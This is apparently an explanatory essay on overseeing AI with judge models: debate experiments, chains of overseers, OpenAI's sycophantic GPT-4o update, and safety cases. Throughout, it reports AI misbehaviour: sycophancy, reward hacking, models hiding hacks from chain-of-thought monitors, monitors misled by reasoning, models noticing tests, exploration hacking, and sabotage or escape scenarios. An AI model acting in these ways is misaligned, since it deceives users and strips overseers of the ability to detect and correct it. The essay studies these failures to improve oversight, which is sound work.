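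The critics then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three set-ups this way and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that a reward model without the story represents people who have no time to read it. Their reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique.

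The human measurements are still valid, because people did accept more wrong outputs after this training. But the measurements show what can happen when the judge, and usually the policy, lacks the facts, so they are little evidence of how often normal training has the same effect. The medical company would make a similar mistake if its judge scored dosing advice without seeing the baby's weight. Doctors could find the resulting errors only if they saw the weight themselves.

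### Debate before a weaker judge

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were mostly weaker models.

Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every set of questions. Consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped on three sets, where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, but giving the judge the article worked better. On the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate helped little or not at all.

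Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the consultant choose its side. The judge then agreed with the consultant equally often whether the consultant was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. The judge followed a wrong choice less often in a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returns to the harder case in which the judge can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic need not disagree, and in the comparison with consultancy the proposer defends its own solution, so neither side has to argue for something it would reject.

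The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. The table gives the gains in points out of 100.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | One critique, compared with judge alone | Full debate, compared with consultancy |
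|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 73.7% and 65.2% | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% and 12.5% | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% and 28.8% | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 67.7% and 59.0% | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | 65.2% and 52.0% | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. In those three pairings, debate also lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same.

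Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, 94–99% of verdicts from judges who saw only that message matched those from judges who read the full debate.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the two pairings where debate failed and the others. The critic's verdicts were no better than the judge's own, so the judge had nothing to gain from them. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. In a reviewed sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. Both problems occurred in both failed pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain the failures, because the first Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing had almost the same gap in solve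 rates, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but opposite results.

The researchers also replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as strong as the debaters. The judge's score without a critic rose from 66 to 80, but the score after a debate stayed at about 84. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A critic can therefore make up for a judge's weakness, so it adds little when the judge is already strong.

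Where debate worked, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge in effect acquired the critic's accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who hopes debate will end the regress, since the critic is a copy of the model under evaluation. Its verdicts helped because nothing in the experiment rewarded it for misleading the judge.

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. The first check can be fairly small. If the critic and judge disagree on 20% of the medical answers, and the critic is right in three-quarters of those cases, the critic is ten percentage points more accurate. Doctors would need to grade about 170 answers for that difference to exceed three standard errors.

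### What happens when training rewards the debaters

Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and trained no model on them. In August, researchers at Google DeepMind did train a model on a judge's verdicts (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

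The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the policy's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same policy also played the critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy directly for correct answers.

The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by training on an imperfect judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps with debate, while with the judge alone it fell after the peak even as the policy's reward kept rising.

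For a company without ground truth, a long plateau is more useful than a short peak two points higher, because the company could stop almost anywhere on the plateau but would need audits to find the peak. It would also struggle to detect the two-point difference, since doctors would have to grade about 3,500 answers from each model before a difference of that size reached two standard errors.

Some of the stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Either change could delay reward hacking without making the judge harder to fool.

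Debate also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think a critic trained without such limits will probably learn to exploit the judge. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

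A developer could notice the runaway critiques without ground truth, because a critic that wins almost every debate is suspicious. It is much harder to tell without ground truth whether a critic with a 100-word limit wins for good reasons. In medicine, doctors would have to provide that ground truth by grading answers from the debates.

Reward hacking happened faster with an even weaker judge, but the researchers could offset this by letting the policy reply to the critic. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from such replies when they measured only verdicts. Replies may matter more once training can reward the critic for bad objections, because the policy can answer those objections.

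### Chains of overseers

If one model can oversee a slightly stronger one, a developer could repeat the step many times, as the optimistic induction argument proposes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to succeed. They had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight:

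- **Mafia.** Villagers discuss which player is secretly eliminating them, and vote on whom to remove.
- **Debate.** A judge hears two models argue opposite answers and picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** The opponent hides a harmful flaw in a program, and the overseer inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** In a role-play, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it, and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model decides what happens.

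The researchers rated the players with Elo, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E and the opponent's is F, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((F − E)/400)). An overseer wins half its games at equal ratings and one in 11 when it is 400 points behind. They then fitted lines relating these game ratings to the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard.

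For a final model 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These figures assume the best number of intermediate overseers. The Debate figure is much higher than the others but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In all four games, the chance falls as the gap widens.

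Whether the overseer or its opponent gains more from general ability depends on the game. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, but stronger opponents did not. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors. Stronger models were no better at hiding the backdoors that worked.

A chain succeeds only if every link does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the links' probabilities of success. Suppose again that the final model is 400 points above the first overseer, and that ability helps both sides equally. Suppose also that the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, so an overseer would beat a model of equal general ability 91% of the time. With n links of equal size, each overseer faces a model 400/n points stronger. The last column assumes that human checks catch four out of five failed links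 and that the developer repairs those before continuing.

| Links | Success of each link | Success of the chain | Success with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 91% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 86% | 48% | 87% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 80% |

Adding links makes each step shorter and safer but gives the chain more chances to fail, so without human checks two links are best. If the task favoured neither side, though, one link would do better, succeeding 9% of the time compared with 6% for two. Human checks improve the result far more than changing the number of links does. However, they require people to recognise a failed link, which is hardest at the end of the chain, where the model is strongest.

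The multiplication treats the links as independent. If related models fail in related ways, five links that each succeed 86% of the time could all succeed together between 32% and 86% of the time. Engels and colleagues also tested only single links, and their opponents were ordinary models following instructions to cheat. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real systems, but they do count against one point in the optimistic argument, because small steps are not enough unless each step is also very reliable. By the same multiplication, a chain of ten links succeeds 99% of the time only if each link succeeds 99.9% of the time.

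### Training on tasks without an answer key

Many tasks, unlike programming and mathematics problems, have no correct answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (May 2026), Ye and Benton asked how much expert supervision such tasks need. In one experiment, a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters wrote short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments.

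A stronger model played the human expert. For each output that it graded, it wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. The everyday judge was about as capable as the policy, and the researchers improved it in rounds:

1. Train the policy on the judge's scores.
2. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
3. Update the judge with them, either by rewriting its instructions or by retraining it.
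4. Continue training the policy with the updated judge.

Ye and Benton measured each method's success as a share of the improvement gained by training directly on the expert's scores. That direct training took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
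| Updated through new instructions | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on the expert's critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The critiques mattered more than the scores. A judge retrained on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the most successful version, began to mislead the policy within 200 training steps of every update. A judge that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both. A doctor who explains what is wrong with an answer may therefore teach a judge much more than one who only accepts or rejects it.

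The expert also had to grade recent outputs. When the researchers restarted training from the original Qwen policy, using the second- or third-round judge produced the full improvement, but using the first-round judge, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. This agrees with the result for starting-model labels in *How to post-train on a surrogate*.

The method that rewrote the judge's instructions used most of its expert grades for audits. For the stories, the researchers used 800 grades to choose between versions of the instructions and another 100 every 50 training steps to check whether the expert's scores had started to fall. They needed about a thousand grades to measure the correlation between judge and expert precisely. Even when the correlation was positive, the expert's scores sometimes fell as training continued. This is consistent with Goldilocks' Law,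 which guarantees a benefit only for a small enough first step, but it limits what a company can conclude from a correlation.

The researchers tried having the expert comment on the outputs where the judge's scores varied most, or where the judge and expert disagreed most, but neither method beat choosing outputs at random. Targeting had been decisive for Li and colleagues, but their audits changed the policy's rewards directly, while these comments only helped to write better instructions for a judge.

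These methods reduce the amount of expert supervision needed, but they still need it regularly. The smallest retraining schedule for stories began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 every 500 steps. If a human expert spent half an hour on each critique, the first batch would take about nine working months. Grading 100,000 outputs at that rate would take 25 working years.

The experiment addresses a shortage of experts, not of expertise, since the expert was stronger than the policy throughout. Success was also measured by that expert's scores. Training directly on those scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers had to stop the training manually, so even the expert's judgment became unreliable under enough optimisation pressure.

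### Gaps in knowledge and disagreements over values

All these researchers except Wen and colleagues used models in place of human evaluators. Using models makes thousands of trials practical, but their weaknesses may not resemble a doctor's. When Elasky and colleagues made a small change to the judges' instructions by removing several warnings, the Qwen judge's score without a critic rose by about 8 points, while the gpt-oss judge's fell by about 7. Nobody can infer from either result how a doctor would respond to the same change.

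The answer keys can be wrong too. In earlier debates about programs from a benchmark called BigCodeBench, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review then flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In one task, both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions and the judge accepted them, but the test expected a list one item shorter, so the judge's decision was wrongly counted as a mistake.

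Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because a correct final number can rest on an unjustified step. The judge in the DeepMind experiment had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment shows that debate led to more correct answers, but not that the reasoning behind them became sounder.

When a question has an answer key, the judge's problem is always that it doesn't know something, which a critic can point out. If the medical model gives a dose for the wrong weight, the critic can quote the correct weight. But suppose a toddler has a fever and seems well, and two doctors disagree about whether the parents should drive to hospital at night. The doctors may agree on every risk and still differ on whether a small chance of serious illness justifies a frightening and probably needless journey. Even a more capable critic would have no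 mistake to expose.

The short stories come closest to a question of values, since readers can reasonably want different things from a story. But Ye and Benton used a single expert, with instructions to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. If 40% of readers enjoy philosophical stories, a judge could copy this expert perfectly, achieve the full measured improvement and still train the policy to write stories that those readers like less. Before auditing such a judge, a company would have to decide whose verdicts count as ground truth.

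## What happened in deployed systems

Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide for web developers, takes its ground truth from the team that builds the product. Its example is an app that suggests mottos and colours for companies. "Experiencing the prehistoric era" fails as a motto for a children's dinosaur playground because it is too formal, and bright yellow fails for a dentist because it brings stained teeth to mind. The team fits a judge to verdicts like these as follows.

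1. Label 30 to 50 outputs as passes or fails, for example 10 passes and 20 fails. The outputs can come from the app's logs, from the team or from another model.
2. Run the judge on them and revise its instructions until it agrees with the team often enough, for example 85% of the time.
3. Draw 30 of the labelled cases at random, allowing repeats, and score the judge again. Do this about ten times to see whether the score is stable.
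4. Check that the judge gives the same verdict each time it sees the same case.
5. Test it on 20 new labelled cases. If the score stays high, the judge is ready.

Using more fails than passes is sensible, because a judge that accepted everything would agree with the team only a third of the time. But the agreement score still combines wrong passes and wrong fails. Any judge that makes four mistakes on the 30 cases scores 87%, and the table shows how different two such judges can be.

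| Where the four mistakes fall | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Agreement if 90% of real outputs are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on bad outputs | 20% | 0% | 98% |
| All on good outputs | 0% | 40% | 64% |

The final test is too small to show whether a judge has reached 85% agreement with the team. If the judge gets 17 of the 20 cases right, its true agreement could be from 62% to 97%. A judge that really agrees with the team 70% of the time has an 11% chance of getting at least 17 right, and one that really agrees 85% of the time has a 35% chance of getting fewer than 17. Even a judge with a perfect score could disagree with the team on about 14% of cases overall. If 13 of the 20 outputs are bad and the judge rejects them all, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

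The test is still worth doing, because revising the judge until it reaches a target inflates its score on the original cases. Suppose ten versions of the instructions each agree with the team 75% of the time. Each version has about a 10% chance of getting at least 26 of the 30 cases right by luck. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version would do so. Revising the judge after it fails the final test and retesting it on the same 20 cases would inflate that score too.

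Repeated sampling from the old cases adds little. Google treats a widely varying score as a sign that the judge is unreliable, but if a judge is right on 85% of 30 cases, its score will vary with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points because there are so few cases. More resampling measures this variation more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

This amount of checking is reasonable for mottos, because it will expose a hopeless judge and a dull motto does little harm. The medical company would need far more. Even if the judge correctly rejected twenty out of twenty bad answers, its false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The procedure also ends once the judge passes, so it includes no audit during training.

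### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had many checks in place in April 2025 when it released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

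The new signal came directly from people, which suggests that human feedback can contribute to failures as well as correct those of machine judges. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time. A user may give one to an answer that encourages them to quit their job in a temper, even if the advice is bad. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

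Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

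The user trial could not have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI compared the models on thumbs-up rates, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used each model. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, so either a real improvement or successful flattery would have produced a good result. A larger trial would have made the case for release look stronger without distinguishing between the two.

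The experts were the only source of evidence that did not depend on what users liked. They were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for the model, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI calls their work spot checks or "vibe checks". They chose their own conversations and reported impressions, so their work could not give an error rate, as an audit of a random sample would. OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions justified holding back an update that had done well on every quantitative measure. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

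The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. Their unease then only doubles the odds that an update is bad, and a company that blocked every update they felt uneasy about would also block 40% of the good ones. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot work out how much weight those doubts deserved.

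Without cancelling the update, OpenAI could have used the testers' impression to decide what to measure next. For example, it could have written pairs of prompts in which users with opposite opinions asked the same question, and counted how often the model agreed with both. A few hundred such pairs would probably have revealed a large change. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made any of this work part of its release process.

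OpenAI reversed the update within about five days. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

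OpenAI's rollback is good evidence that developers can correct some failures quickly. OpenAI still had a version of the model that it considered acceptable, so it did not need to repair the reward, collect new labels or retrain anything. In Christiano's low-stakes setting, the delay before a correction is the time needed to retrain, but a company that can go back to an earlier model may recover much sooner.

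The speed also depended on the kind of failure. Flattery is visible in a single conversation, and many people were having those conversations. A slightly wrong dose in the medical company's answers would take far longer to notice, because parents might like those answers just as much. Rolling back a model also doesn't undo the effects it has already had. OpenAI's concerns about its update included mental health and risky behaviour, where one bad conversation can matter.

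The episode counts against relying on human checks without deciding what happens when they conflict with other evidence. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. More testers would have made little difference in April if the company had still been free to follow the user trials instead.

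### When training changes the evidence

Auditors can often read a current model's reasoning as well as its answer, because many models first write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that another model could catch reward hacking in programming tasks by reading this text, and that this could work far better than looking at actions and outputs alone. Even GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, this way. This is encouraging for the judge-alignment regress, because a weaker judge can oversee a stronger policy if the policy writes down what it is doing.

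The method stops working if training teaches the policy to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to the safety of one of its most capable models, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. A passage of the report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened when Google put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning in a small training run. The run was not part of any production model.

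| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the comparison involves only two runs.

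A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the starting model produced 1,000 reward hacks on some set of tasks, and that number rose by 26%, in line with the increase in signs of hacking in the solutions.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |

With the reward, there were a quarter more hacks than before, and four times as many that the model didn't write about. But an auditor who counted only the hacks it wrote about would report a 10% fall, and one who counted hacking-related words would report a 61% fall.

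This changes how much human checking is necessary. If the medical company's doctors read only the answers whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, they would catch 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end, but they couldn't tell that the share had fallen unless they also checked a random sample of the other answers. If 1% of all answers involve a shortcut, they would need about 820 of these random checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. Random checks against ground truth work regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning, but the doctors have to work through each answer in full.

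In passages that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, because it wants to remain able to read the model's reasoning. This is in some tension with the training experiments, in which audits stopped cheating only when the results changed the reward. A company can use some human checks to correct the reward and reserve others for measurement, but it then has to pay for both sets and keep the second from influencing training.

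Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model, to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. The percentage doesn't show how much the model's reasoning changed as a result. But the repetition weakens the argument that occasional checks are enough because developers learn from their mistakes. Fixing one leak had not produced a process that prevented the next.

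Reasoning can also become unreliable without any direct pressure. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training, and a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later repeated it with open models. UK AISI told the models about weaknesses in a programming environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit these. The reward still favoured doing so, and the models learned to exploit the weaknesses during training.

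In one of these runs, a model trained without a penalty on KL divergence reasoned openly about its hacks. In another, a model trained with the penalty also hacked, but its reasoning did not match what it did. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the starting model's innocent text while the reward changed the final answer. Two runs are very little evidence, but if the effect is real, it complicates the advice to limit optimisation pressure through KL divergence, because a policy could stay close to its starting point on average by continuing to write reassuring explanations while it hacks.

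Auditing is getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release.

### What outsiders can learn from published tests

When a company releases a leading model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it has run. Even a very long system card can lack the figures a reader needs to assess a judge. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, yet Zvi often had no way to interpret its scores. He also found, most clearly for sycophancy, that Google had compared the model with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new model always came out ahead.

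*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a test in which UK AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Apparently the explanations persuaded it that the actions were acceptable, although OpenAI's system card gives no reason for the decline in detection.

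The card also doesn't give the number of records in the comparison. If both percentages are simple counts over the same records, there were at least 37, the smallest number that can produce both. The margin of error on the gap of 32 percentage points would be about 20 points with 37 records and about 4 points with 1,000. Reading the reasoning therefore almost certainly made this monitor worse, but a reader can't tell whether the effect was slight or severe. Other tests mentioned in the same article found situations in which reading the reasoning helped.

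For a time, OpenAI had also asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Kohli found that even judges from different families share many errors, so an outside auditor who must use the developer's model as a monitor has little reason to expect independent mistakes.

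Test results may also not hold in ordinary use. Exame reports that OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. On one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, the company's programming agent. These figures make Kaur's worry about models that recognise tests more pressing, and are a reason to audit real sessions, even though doing so reduces users' privacy.

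The accounts described here are credible evidence that such failures happen, since companies have little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes. But they are nearly useless for estimating how often failures happen, because they include only failures that people noticed and chose to write about. Developers also tend to find the failures they have tests for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

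The record of fast corrections has the same bias. Suppose ten releases each contain a serious flaw. The developers find five of the flaws within a week, and the other five are still unknown a year later. Every published account will describe a flaw found within a week, so the average time to detection will look very short. OpenAI's five days show how quickly a company can act on a problem it can see, but not how long other problems go unnoticed.

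A company could estimate how many errors it misses by planting known ones. Suppose the medical company adds 100 dangerous answers to those its reviewers check, without sending them to any parent, and the reviewers catch 60. If they also find 30 real dangerous answers in the same period, there were probably about 50, and about 20 got through. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to recognise as the real ones. That is easiest to ensure for mistakes the doctors already know about, but OpenAI's testers had no name for what they had noticed until after the release.

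## What a safety case would have to show about the judge

Some failures only appear after release, so a company needs reasons before then to believe that the failures it has missed are tolerable. A safety case sets out those reasons. By 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to writing similar documents.

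*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a system trained through debate. It is a sketch because some of the evidence it needs does not exist yet. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human labour. The developers then reset the data centre.

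The argument has four key claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, so neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, called ε′.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, called ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

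Claim 1 is false if the agent engages in exploration hacking, which means it never tries certain winning strategies, so training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never raise the one objection that would expose its opponent. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out reliably, and they conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Two gaps between the judge and the truth

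The judge matters most for claim 2. Debate is needed because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks the judge about each one. They need to show that this procedure's answers are mostly true. They also need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers, which is the purpose of the prover-estimator protocol.

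The procedure's answers can only be as good as the judge's verdicts. The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgment, so it can be wrong because the people it imitates are wrong or because it imitates them badly. The safety case needs a limit on the systematic error from each source.

An ordinary judge audit measures only the second kind of error. Suppose the medical company's judge disagrees with its doctors on 1% of questions, and the doctors are wrong on a different 1%. The judge is wrong on 2%, but an audit by those doctors would report 1%. To find the rest, the company needs questions whose answers it knows from another source. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with the truth. They acknowledge that people who judge mathematics well may be worse at judging other subjects. In fields without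 known answers, researchers can test only for the biases they have thought of.

Buhl and colleagues' main worry about bad imitation is that the simulated judge misrepresents human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. A developer could try to show that the judge is incapable of this, but that argument may fail for judges capable enough to be useful. Buhl and colleagues hope that the methods that keep the agent honest will also work on the judge. Those methods need a reward that developers already trust, and for the judge that reward would have to come from human verdicts. The safety case therefore contains the judge-alignment regress, which ends only if people supply enough good verdicts.

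Buhl and colleagues do not say how much systematic error would be low enough. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, even though they exclude questions that involve value judgments. A finished version of their argument could support trust in an agent's account of an experiment, but it would not show that the medical model strikes the right balance between reassuring parents and sending them to hospital.

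### Working back from the harm

Claim 4 offers one way to decide how much error is acceptable. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause unacceptable harm. Since nobody knows where the judge fails, Buhl and colleagues assume every mistake does as much damage as a skilled adversary could cause. The safety case then has to show that the agent cannot make Z mistakes before the next reset.

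If an agent takes a million actions and ε is 0.1%, about a thousand of them may be bad, so Z must be above a thousand. In general, for N actions, ε must be below Z/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes a random sample of about 3N/Z checks with no errors found. The table gives the figures for a million actions.

| Bad actions that could be ruinous (Z) | Limit on ε | Clean random checks | Time at five minutes a check |
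|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours, or about 12 working years |

If ten bad actions could be ruinous, people would have to check the equivalent of nearly a third of everything the agent does. Even then, if the error rate were exactly one in 100,000, the agent would make ten mistakes on average, and ten or more about half the time. To bring that chance below 1%, the average would have to be about four, and showing that takes roughly 730,000 clean checks. Five minutes per check is also optimistic for research tasks that would take a person days.

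These figures assume that mistakes are independent. With an average error rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 actions has one mistake on average. The chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million if mistakes are independent, but if they come in groups of ten, one run in ten could have ten mistakes at the same average rate. The safety case has to allow for grouped mistakes because it assumes a skilled adversary.

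A random sample of single actions cannot distinguish these patterns well, so auditors would have to sample whole runs. To show that fewer than one run in a thousand contains ten mistakes, they would need to check about 3,000 runs, or three million actions, and find no run with ten mistakes.

The same reasoning gives a rough target for the judge. Suppose the agent's arguments are as stable as the earlier argument about 60 drug studies, in which errors in the parts could at most quadruple in the conclusion. To keep the agent's error rate at 0.1%, the judge could be systematically wrong on no more than one small claim in 4,000. If the company divides this equally between the doctors' own errors and the judge's errors in imitating them, both error rates must be below one in 8,000. If ten bad actions could be ruinous, both rates must be below one in 800,000.

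No group of doctors could show that it is wrong less than once in 800,000 judgments, so a company in this position should try to raise Z instead. Raising Z tenfold allows the judge ten times as much error. To raise Z, the company could remove the agent's access to sensitive systems, divide the work into shorter runs with a reset after each, or require a person to approve certain steps.

Z is also hard to establish. Buhl and colleagues would ask experts to work out how an agent could carry out sabotage, but continued training may teach the agent more damaging actions and so lower Z. The agent might also spread its sabotage over many runs by making statements that are true but slightly misleading.

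The company also has to decide what harm is unacceptable. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. People would have been better off without the robot, but the broken vase isn't a catastrophe. If the company counts every harm of this size as unacceptable, Z is one and almost no deployment passes. If it counts only catastrophes, Z can be much larger, but the safety case then permits a lot of ordinary damage.

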